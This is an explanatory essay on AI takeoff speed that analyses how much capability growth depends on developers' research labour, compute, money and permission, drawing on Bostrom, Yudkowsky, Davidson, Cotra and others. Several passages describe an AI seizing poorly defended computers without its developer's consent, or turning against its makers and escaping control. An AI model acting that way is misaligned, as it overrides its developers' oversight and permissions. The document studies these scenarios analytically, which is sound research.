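# AI takeoff speed and how far capability growth depends on developers' help

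## What it means for AI growth to depend on its developers

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, measured it in clock time. His endpoint, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, was a "strongly superintelligent" system, one with far more intelligence than all of present-day humanity combined.

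How long takeoff lasts depends partly on who improves the AI. A system that matches human experts can do AI research and so help build its successor. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, with or without people involved. Some writers expect the system itself to drive most of the growth soon after it reaches expert level. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of improvement. Others think the developers will drive growth, because they want a better system and will supply whatever the current one lacks. Sceptics doubt that either the system or its developers can make growth fast, since experiments, chip factories and customers all take time.

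These views differ over what would happen to AI progress if developers stopped helping. The question is hard to answer in this form because developers help in several different ways.

### What a developer supplies

Developers' most visible contribution is research labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI systems already do much of the coding. Judgement is harder to hand over, because someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test, watch large training runs for signs of failure, and intervene while they are under way.

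Computing power, or "compute", has three uses. Training compute goes into making a system. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute runs finished systems, whether they are answering customers or writing code for the developer's own staff. The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small share of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the share was a minority at all three despite their very different budgets.

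An automated researcher is a model running on inference compute, so a company that replaces staff with AI moves a cost from its payroll to its spending on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Such a developer needs more machines, though it may need fewer people for a given amount of research.

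Models also need data, and developers spend substantial sums on material for the stages of training that come after a model has learned from a large mass of text. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company's filing for its stock-market listing, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, shows future commitments of at least $542 billion. The filing also shows that Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its compute. These companies compete with Anthropic and could decide to serve their own needs first.

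Finally, developers also supply permission. A system runs because someone lets it run, and it can do only what its access rights allow. The main distinction is between internal and external deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and external deployment as making it available to customers or the public. The same model can have very different powers in the two settings. Customers get metered access through a fixed interface, with filters and usage restrictions. Inside the company, the model may have fewer safeguards and may be able to read the private codebase, modify experimental code and launch training runs.

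Companies usually deploy AI systems internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can, and that competition may lead them to cut back on external release. If so, outsiders will see the least of the systems that contribute most to AI research.

### Three kinds of independence

"AI that no longer needs its developers" could therefore mean at least three things:

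- **Independence from human research labour.** AI systems can carry on AI research without human researchers.
- **Independence from the institution's resources and permission.** AI systems can obtain compute, data and money, and keep running, without the consent of the organisation that built them.
- **Independence from human physical labour.** AI systems can maintain and expand the mines, factories, power stations and data centres on which they run.

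An AI system can do research without human researchers and still depend on people for access to computers and for physical upkeep. Suppose a company's AI proposes the ideas, writes and runs the experiments, reads the results and trains its own successor, and progress has not slowed since the company sent its researchers home. The system still runs on chips that the company rents, through accounts that the company can close. If a manager revokes its access to the cluster, the research stops the same day. It would also stop, somewhat later, if nobody replaced failed parts or kept the power station running.

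A model can also be beyond the need for its developer's permission but unable to improve itself. This could happen if a thief copied it onto a private server.

Evidence that AI can do the research without people, such as AI agents beating human researchers at some experimental task, is not evidence that AI can grow without an institution's permission, computers and money. Somebody gave the agents in those experiments their compute budget. People arguing about takeoff often infer the second claim from the first.

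Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave separate personal estimates for these possibilities on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10 per cent chance that the leading company would have nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She gave 2.5 per cent to "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI systems that could survive and keep growing in number if every human died. She gave 0.5 per cent to a population of AI systems that operates outside anyone's control and that even the US military could not destroy or bring back under control. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how close self-sufficiency is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with them both, Cotra considers it nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

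### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The word "takeoff" is also ambiguous. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI abilities grow, from impact takeoff, which is how fast their effects on the world grow. He measures capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Because this measure depends on what AI could do, it fully counts a capable system that nobody uses, even though that system has no impact.

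In 2023, Davidson guessed that the capability stretch would take about three years. Putting AI to work, from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, would take about ten, assuming that the AI does what its makers intend. He had three reasons for the gap. New technologies such as computers typically take decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. Workers and organisations that AI would replace will try to block it. And people will hesitate to let AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe. These delay a system's use but do not stop it from improving in the laboratory, so deployment choices affect impact more directly than they affect capability.

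AI research is the exception. Davidson expected impact there to follow capability closely, since regulation constrains it less and developers have strong incentives to use their best systems in their own work. Internal deployment therefore contributes directly to further capability gains, while external deployment contributes indirectly, for instance through revenue that buys more chips.

A developer can also deliberately let AI's capabilities grow faster than its effects on the world. It might keep its best system for research, leaving the outside economy largely unchanged, and release the results only once progress has levelled off. Davidson thought this could end in an extremely fast impact takeoff. He expected something similar from an AI that turns against its makers. Human decisions about deployment limit its effects on the world until it forces its way around them, at which point it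 gains the second kind of independence.

Cotra prefers to define takeoff speed by its effects in the outside world, because "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) and "superintelligence" are such vague terms. One of her measures, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, is how fast physical technology would advance once AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

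On the fast view, AI accelerates AI research for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months or even days. On the slow view, this feedback loop can't start until the whole industry behind AI is physically automated, so the change takes years. The two views disagree about whether growth has to wait until AI no longer depends on human physical labour. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with research speeding up modestly or continuing at its previous pace.

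### Measuring dependence by removing the people

Cotra has also proposed measuring dependence by how far a sector's output or rate of progress would fall if all the people were removed from it. In every major sector so far, she writes in Planned Obsolescence, the fall would have been 100 per cent. Farming has tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve.

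She derives three thresholds from this. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss from removing people first drops below 100 per cent, so that machines can barely keep it going by themselves. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only adds cost for someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar.

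The loss from removing the machines and the loss from removing the people can add up to more than 100 per cent. In farming, for example, Cotra reckons that giving up modern machinery would cut yields by well over 90 per cent, and removing the people would still cut them by 100 per cent.

The explanation is the difference between substitutes and complements. Suppose a bakery has plenty of flour and two ovens, one baking 60 loaves an hour and the other 40. The ovens are substitutes, because each can do the other's job. Losing the first cuts output by 60 per cent and losing the second cuts it by 40 per cent, so the losses add up to 100 per cent. Ovens and flour are complements, because each is of little use without the other. Losing all the flour or all the ovens cuts output by 100 per cent, so those two losses add up to 200 per cent. People and machines on a farm are much more like ovens and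 flour than like two ovens.

AI systems and human researchers probably fall somewhere in between. If removing a laboratory's people would cut progress by 70 per cent and removing its AI systems would cut it by 80 per cent, the laboratory has reached parity but still depends heavily on its staff. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because until a laboratory reaches adequacy, removing the people would stop all progress, and no loss can be larger than that. The same reasoning applies to the developer's other contributions. If AI researchers are good substitutes for human ones but complements to chips, a laboratory could lose its people with little effect on progress and still be unable to make progress without its chips.

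Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research is stricter than parity. AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25 per cent. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", and warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecaster's median time to a milestone that seems only a few years off. The definition doesn't require anyone to leave. Cotra imagines human researchers setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, for teams of thousands of AI agents that run dozens of experiments on their own. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between research that AI could do at the same quality and cost and research that companies have handed over to it. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs well after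 AI becomes able to do the work.

She expects two domains, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. Each domain has three thresholds, which makes six milestones.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequacy** | With no human researchers, AI systems still make some progress | With no human workers, AI systems and machines still produce some output |
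| **Parity** | Losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing all the people | Losing the AI systems would cut output more than losing all the people |
| **Supremacy** | Research goes faster without people | Output is higher without people |

The research column tracks the first kind of independence, and the production column tracks the third, which Cotra expects to come later. Neither covers the second, because her thought experiment removes the people who do the work but leaves the company's chips, bank account and permissions in place. An AI could therefore reach research supremacy and still stop if its developer cut off its access.

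The test is also hard to run, because nobody is going to fire a whole research staff to see what happens. Cotra points out that adequacy in particular could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only barely manage it. Chan and colleagues suggest measures that a company could record instead, such as the number of researchers it employs, how it divides its compute, and which actions its AI systems may take without human approval. Their proposal closest to Cotra's test is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to AI systems alone, people alone, and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do better than the AI systems alone, people are still adding something. How much they add will depend on the tasks, since well-defined work favours AI systems alone, while ambiguous projects that run for months favour teams that include people.

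## The case that a system can drive its own growth

The argument that developers' help soon stops mattering goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

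In an earlier essay, Good (1962) expected people to start the process. They would pay for and build a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical successor. After that, human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

The argument depends mostly on Good's definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual would not need human researchers. A weaker machine might still need them. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out that a system able to run a household could count as generally intelligent yet be useless in an AI laboratory. Until a system can do the laboratory's work, the speed of human thought limits progress and growth continues as usual. Good's definition also covers only intellectual work, so it leaves out the chips and electricity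 the machine needs.

### Yudkowsky's fast and local rise

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single system could do this, while Hanson expected improvement to depend on many small insights from a large community.

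Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* compares self-improvement to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount each year, while one who reinvests it earns a growing amount. Human engineers improving computers are like the first investor, since their brains stay much the same however good the computers get. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the second. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to peter out, as each improvement made the next one smaller, or to accelerate explosively. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought was unlikely.

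One reader of the post pointed out that compound growth can have any interest rate, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a moderate speed when he had also written that no mathematics would predict the path. He answered that one can know Earth is a small target without being able to predict an asteroid's exact course. That reply works only if moderate speeds are a small part of the range of possible speeds, and he gave no way to measure this. Ord also finds that growth can do more than fizzle or explode. For example, it can outpace every exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date.

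Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a sudden rise, which bear more directly on what developers supply. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then gets more computing power without its developer's consent, either by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or by finding a legal way to rent more. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, but every later improvement would run on all of the new hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it sustains a chain reaction.

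Yudkowsky also believed that the world had an "overhang" of computing power, meaning far more than it knew how to use. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If AI lacked software for thinking, whoever found it could get a large jump in capability from existing machines. He expected the real runaway to begin when an AI could do AI theory, by which he meant the ability to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code.

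Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools, but never came close to taking over. Yudkowsky replied that the difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better mind helps with every part of designing its successor, while a better mouse helps its inventors only a little with the next one.

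### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

Bostrom put the same idea into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains how he used optimisation power and recalcitrance to predict takeoff speed. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low because a nearly finished AI might lack only one last insight, because a machine that could read might quickly absorb what people had written, and because a project could buy more hardware. He expected optimisation power to rise, first as human-level AI attracted money and attention, and then much faster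 after the crossover, when the system itself did most of the work of improving it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one.

The post restates the crossover as the point at which most of a project's inputs are its own outputs, and uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google's products would have to help with nearly everything its employees do.

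An AI company is much closer to driving its own growth than a search company is, because its product can do research. How close depends on which inputs count. If only research labour counts, the crossover to mostly self-driven growth comes when AI does most of the research. If chips, power and money count too, it comes much later, since even a company with no human researchers would buy most of what it uses from others.

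### What it would cost to withdraw the people

A small model shows what the crossover implies for dependence. Let *I* be the system's ability, *P* the contribution of its human researchers, *cI* the system's own contribution, which grows with its ability, and *R* its recalcitrance. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, adapts a linear model of this form from the book:

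dI/dt = (P + cI) / R

At the crossover, *cI* equals *P*, so removing the people halves the rate of improvement. When *cI* reaches 3*P*, people supply a quarter of the effort, and removing them slows improvement by 25 per cent. Cotra's definition of full automation requires a slowdown of less than 25 per cent, so the system meets it once *cI* exceeds 3*P*.

Now suppose that the two contributions multiply:

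dI/dt = (P × cI) / R

Setting *P* to zero makes the whole expression zero, however able the system has become.

| System's contribution | Loss without people, if contributions add | Loss without people, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| cI = P (crossover) | 50% | 100% |
| cI = 3P | 25% | 100% |
| cI = 9P | 10% | 100% |
| cI = 99P | 1% | 100% |

The self-driven view is strongest in the additive version. Suppose that *P* and *R* are constant and that total effort, *P* + *cI*, doubles every six months. The system then takes six months to get from the crossover to *cI* = 3*P*. If all the researchers left at the crossover, improvement would immediately slow by half, but the system's own contribution would then double every six months. It would reach any higher level of ability at most six months later than if they had stayed. If they left at *cI* = 3*P*, the delay would be at most about two and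 a half months.

None of this follows if the contributions of people and AI multiply, because the conclusion that people soon stop mattering assumes that AI can substitute for them in research. The assumption is true by definition of Good's ultraintelligent machine. But a real system might do 95 per cent of the work very well and still be unable to judge which results to trust. If research can't proceed without that judgement, removing the people stops it. Once the system learned to judge results too, it could continue without them. Dependence on people could therefore stay near total for a long time and then fall suddenly, because by then the system would already be contributing far more than they were.

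Recalcitrance appears in both equations but not in either column of losses, because it divides the human and machine contributions alike. It affects how fast the system improves but not the share of that improvement due to people, so a system could drive its own growth and still grow slowly.

Compute is harder to remove from the model than people are. In the simple economic model that Ord discusses, the amount of AI labour is the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it, so the *c* in the equations above includes a quantity of chips. If the chips' owner switches them off, the system contributes nothing, even where people and AI are perfect substitutes. The additive model therefore supports independence from human research labour but not from whoever controls the data centre.

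### Is the case for speed strong enough?

Bostrom's chapter also aimed to show that takeoff would probably be quick. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs its argument in ten steps, some of them assumptions that the chapter leaves unstated:

1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. Recalcitrance probably falls or holds steady when AI reaches human level.
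3. More effort goes into AI research after that.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays about that high for a while before the crossover.
5. Either a ratio that high is enough for explosive growth, or the crossover is near.
6. Human-level AI therefore reaches the crossover within minutes to years.
7. Beyond the crossover, effort climbs ever faster as the AI's own ability grows.
8. Recalcitrance grows little between the crossover and superintelligence.
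9. The AI therefore gets from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligence within minutes to years.

The post's author doubted the argument, and thought its most controversial step was the claim that high effort before the crossover either causes an explosion by itself or brings the crossover close. The post also includes evidence that more effort may not speed up progress much. Rich countries' funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet several measures of the technology's progress continued in surprisingly straight lines.

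In the discussion below the post, one participant called the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak. Unused hardware or unread text can boost a system only once, and developers would probably have used both before reaching human level. Cheaper hardware helps every software project, so it gives no special reason to expect an explosion in AI. The argument therefore needs optimisation power to grow enormously, but projects often attract more money and attention without coming close to the rest of the world as a source of their own inputs. Bostrom gave no figures for how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay. The participant didn't claim that a fast takeoff was impossible.

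Others defended the idea of a boost at human level. They suggested that a weaker system might be unable to read at all, so the library would stay unread until just before the system reached human level. One of them admitted that this still leaves unexplained why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly. A human-level system might also earn or steal money for more hardware, though this would make more difference to nine people in a basement than to a government project that already had plenty.

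A better reply is that an AI project that has automated its research can copy its researchers, while most projects that attract money have to hire more people, who are scarce and slow to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* supplies the missing figure, arguing that soon after AI research is fully automated, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. In the additive model, *cI* would then pass 3*P* almost at once. This is a good answer to the objection that optimisation power wouldn't grow unusually fast. But it assumes full automation, and it doesn't show how much progress the extra researchers would produce, which is the doubt that the renewable energy figures raise.

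### Rising difficulty and the limits of prediction

Benthall attacked the formula from the other side. If recalcitrance is constant, the additive model gives exponential growth. But easy improvements may come first and leave harder ones behind. Let recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, as *a* + *bI*:

dI/dt = (P + cI) / (a + bI)

As *I* becomes large, the right-hand side approaches *c*/*b*. The system then gains a fixed amount of ability each year, so there is no explosion.

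The equation shows that an explosion isn't inevitable, but Benthall says it isn't decisive. Much depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. If it rose only with the square root of *I*, growth would keep accelerating, though less than exponentially. We need estimates of research returns to tell which case is realistic. *Hard Takeoff* had already questioned why the easy gains should run out at or below human level rather than far above it. Benthall's equation also doesn't change the result of withdrawing the developers' help. When *I* is large, growth settles at *c*/*b* with or without them.

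His other argument concerns prediction, which he takes to be part of every kind of intelligence. He models a predictor that starts with some beliefs, collects data and updates the beliefs by the rules of probability. It can get better in four ways, and he finds an obstacle to each:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate its updates more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
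- **Starting beliefs.** It has no intelligent way to improve these by itself, because they are by definition what it believes before seeing any data.
- **Data.** It can always use better data, but has to get them from the world outside.

A system that only rewrites its own code would therefore run out of improvements, and would need faster hardware and better data above all.

The best reply to Benthall is that a ceiling can exist and still be very high. *Hard Takeoff* makes this point about physical limits, and *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* quotes a similar conclusion from the researcher Kaj Sotala, who accepted that prediction has limits but thought AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Benthall's model does not show that people are near the ceiling. However, this reply does not answer his point about hardware and data, which a system needs and at present gets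 largely through its developer.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) raises a more abstract objection. Under its formal measure of intelligence, a single machine can't design one more intelligent than itself. The paper acknowledges that this result might not apply to designers working together. An automated laboratory would run many AI researchers side by side, so the theorem is little evidence about whether such a laboratory could improve its systems.

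### Data centres, or a brain in a basement

Today's AI systems are evidence against several of these premises. The idle hardware Yudkowsky described is hard to find when a single company can spend almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months. Language models learn from a large mass of human text long before they match experts, so the unread library is gone too. A participant in the 2014 discussion had asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before it reached that level. Large companies also build the frontier systems, and a system that escaped from one would have to find a great deal of computing power elsewhere to continue the same kind of research.

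Heavy use of compute does not undermine Good's main premise. Designing AI is still intellectual work, and a system that can do all of it can replace the people who do it now. Large data centres strengthen one part of Yudkowsky's argument, because a single software improvement can benefit every copy running on them. But the need for so much compute casts doubt on the premise that a system could do all this by itself, on whatever machines it could find.

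Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends that premise. He expects large language models to fall short of superintelligence, and some future algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, to get there with far less compute. As evidence, he argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system, and notes that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome. Yet people with that same brain design, which evolved among hunter-gatherers, went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

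From this and his other views about how the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of further research and arrive within two years. Language models learn mostly by imitating people, which gets them to useful abilities quickly but naturally limits how far they can go. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from scratch. Such a program takes a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human, but little more to bring well beyond it.

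In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, with no particular increase in optimisation power. The AI doesn't have to improve itself, though he thinks doing so could shorten the last stretch. Developers' help stops mattering for a different reason than in Good's argument, where the machine takes over a large job from its makers. In Byrnes's argument the job is nearly finished, so a small team can complete it before the AI has any customers or much use inside the company. The team also wouldn't depend on a cloud provider that could cut it off. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

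One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core, since a thirty-page guide could explain much of how to build one, yet they took years of research to develop. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 addition that language models needed a long series of improvements largely because they rely on data and compute, so a brain-like system wouldn't need such a series. But an early, inefficient version of the brain-like algorithm might work on a large cluster well before anyone could fit it onto a graphics card. The companies with the most chips would then get it working first, and their help would matter for longer.

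Byrnes's low opinion of language models looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. He expected them to remain research aids, like programming libraries and search engines, yet they already do much of the coding in AI research. That doesn't refute his narrower claim that language models will never found and run a billion-dollar company without human help. He also says he would hardly care if they discovered the new algorithm themselves, because the danger he has in mind comes afterwards. His figure of thirty person-years has much less support than his claim that a better algorithm exists. The brain is evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but we can't infer from it how long engineers would need to copy it.

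## The case that developers will supply the help themselves

A fairly common view among people at the large AI companies is that AI will need a great deal of help to grow, and that it will get this help because the companies want to automate their own research. Few of them expect a single graphics card to be enough. On this view, the self-improving system is the company and its AI together. The staff and the current model build the next model, which then helps them build the one after.

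AI companies have good reasons to automate AI research, so an AI they develop wouldn't need to trick anyone into helping it improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. The work is also unusually easy to automate because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and nobody has better data on it than the companies. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

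### From gradual takeoff to "humans plus AI"

The idea grew out of Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world.

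Christiano called this a slow takeoff. By his test, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

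If Christiano is right, laboratories will already be using weaker systems for much of their work when an AI first matches human researchers. By then, people using those systems will have found many of the improvements that Yudkowsky expected a single AI to find on its own.

*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, a forum post from early 2022, applies this to AI research. Copilot is a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The post complains that people had argued mostly about whether an AI could take off without human assistance, and had neglected the case where AI helps people make better AI, with people involved throughout. It considers three self-improving units of different sizes:

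- all of humanity, with everything it uses;
- everyone working on code generation, with their tools;
- the employees building the next version of one model, with the current version.

The post's author thought the last of these was the most worth studying. A small unit that uses its own output can improve quickly, and can do so in secret if it needs few outside discoveries, but it has less labour to draw on.

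In the post's example, a tool correctly completes 1 per cent of its developers' lines of code, which makes them about 1 per cent more productive, so the next version arrives 1.01 times as fast. One commenter objected that the next version arrives sooner only if it takes less than 1.01 times as much work to develop. If it takes exactly that much, the extra work cancels the productivity gain and new versions keep arriving at the same intervals. The company and its AI can therefore improve each other without progress speeding up.

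Another commenter thought that useful but limited AI assistance was evidence for a slower takeoff, because people are slower than machines and limit the speed of any process that needs both. The commenter also took the assistance as evidence against a critical threshold, because a system well below human level was already helping to advance AI. The author replied that the threshold might still lie ahead. That is possible, so early assistance is weak evidence for either side.

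### Davidson's model and its successors

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, turned the joint growth of developers and AI into an economic model. It tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer calculations. Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

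He first estimated how long human investment alone would take to close this gap, as if companies used their AI systems only for demonstrations. Assuming effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, a rough calculation gives eight years. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives about twelve years for human effort alone. When AI also automates part of the work on software, hardware and the wider economy, the estimate falls to about five years.

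The median of about three years comes from running the model many times with different assumptions. In some runs, the gap to close is smaller, or AI automates its own field before it automates the rest of the economy. The middle 80 per cent of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would let companies multiply their software research more than tenfold.

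The drop from twelve years to five is more informative about dependence than the median. It shows how much the AI's own work adds in the model while people keep investing. Because the model never removes that investment, the drop doesn't show how fast AI would grow without it. The model also leaves out data and the delays between developing a system and using it.

Later work has largely replaced this model with ones that deal more directly with whether developers have to keep adding anything. Forethought's analysis, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, narrowed the question to whether software progress could speed itself up after full automation. In July 2026, Davidson and three economists modelled software and hardware together. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain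 hard to automate. Also that month, Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute.

### One company, 2025 to 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be especially good at AI research so that it can move faster than its American and Chinese competitors. The scenario tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 2 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in two weeks without AI. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments.

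| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |

In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model by March 2027. Together they do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. Experiments still take time, and Agent-3 is weaker at "research taste", the ability to decide what to study and which experiments to run. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage teams of agents and supply the skills the agents lack.

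The multiplier also covers only algorithms, which the authors say account for about half of AI progress. If compute kept growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 4 would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* instead assumes that training compute stops increasing once AI can do the best coder's job faster and cheaply, so all later progress has to come from better research.

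A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. The authors thought the changes they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. The *AI Futures Model*, which replaced their forecasts in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the difference came from expecting smaller speed-ups before full automation. This is a significant concession, because those speed-ups are what a company and its AI can achieve while people still do part of the work.

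### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two parts: AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. In more detail, it goes like this:

1. A company finishes a better AI system and puts it to work on research almost immediately.
2. The system does more of the research tasks than its predecessor did, and does them faster or better.
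3. The enlarged workforce of people and AI finds better algorithms, training data and code.
4. The company uses these to build a successor, which joins the workforce in turn.

A successor can add to the workforce in two ways. If it needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies. If it is more capable, the company has about the same number of copies, but each is a better researcher. The paper treats the two as equivalent in its calculations but acknowledges that this is questionable, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one.

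The AI workforce could become very large. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. One estimate treats each run as a researcher's working day, which makes OpenAI's daily output equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands AI companies now employ. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

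This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers. But on the central estimate, even a tenth of that capacity would support about two million AI researchers.

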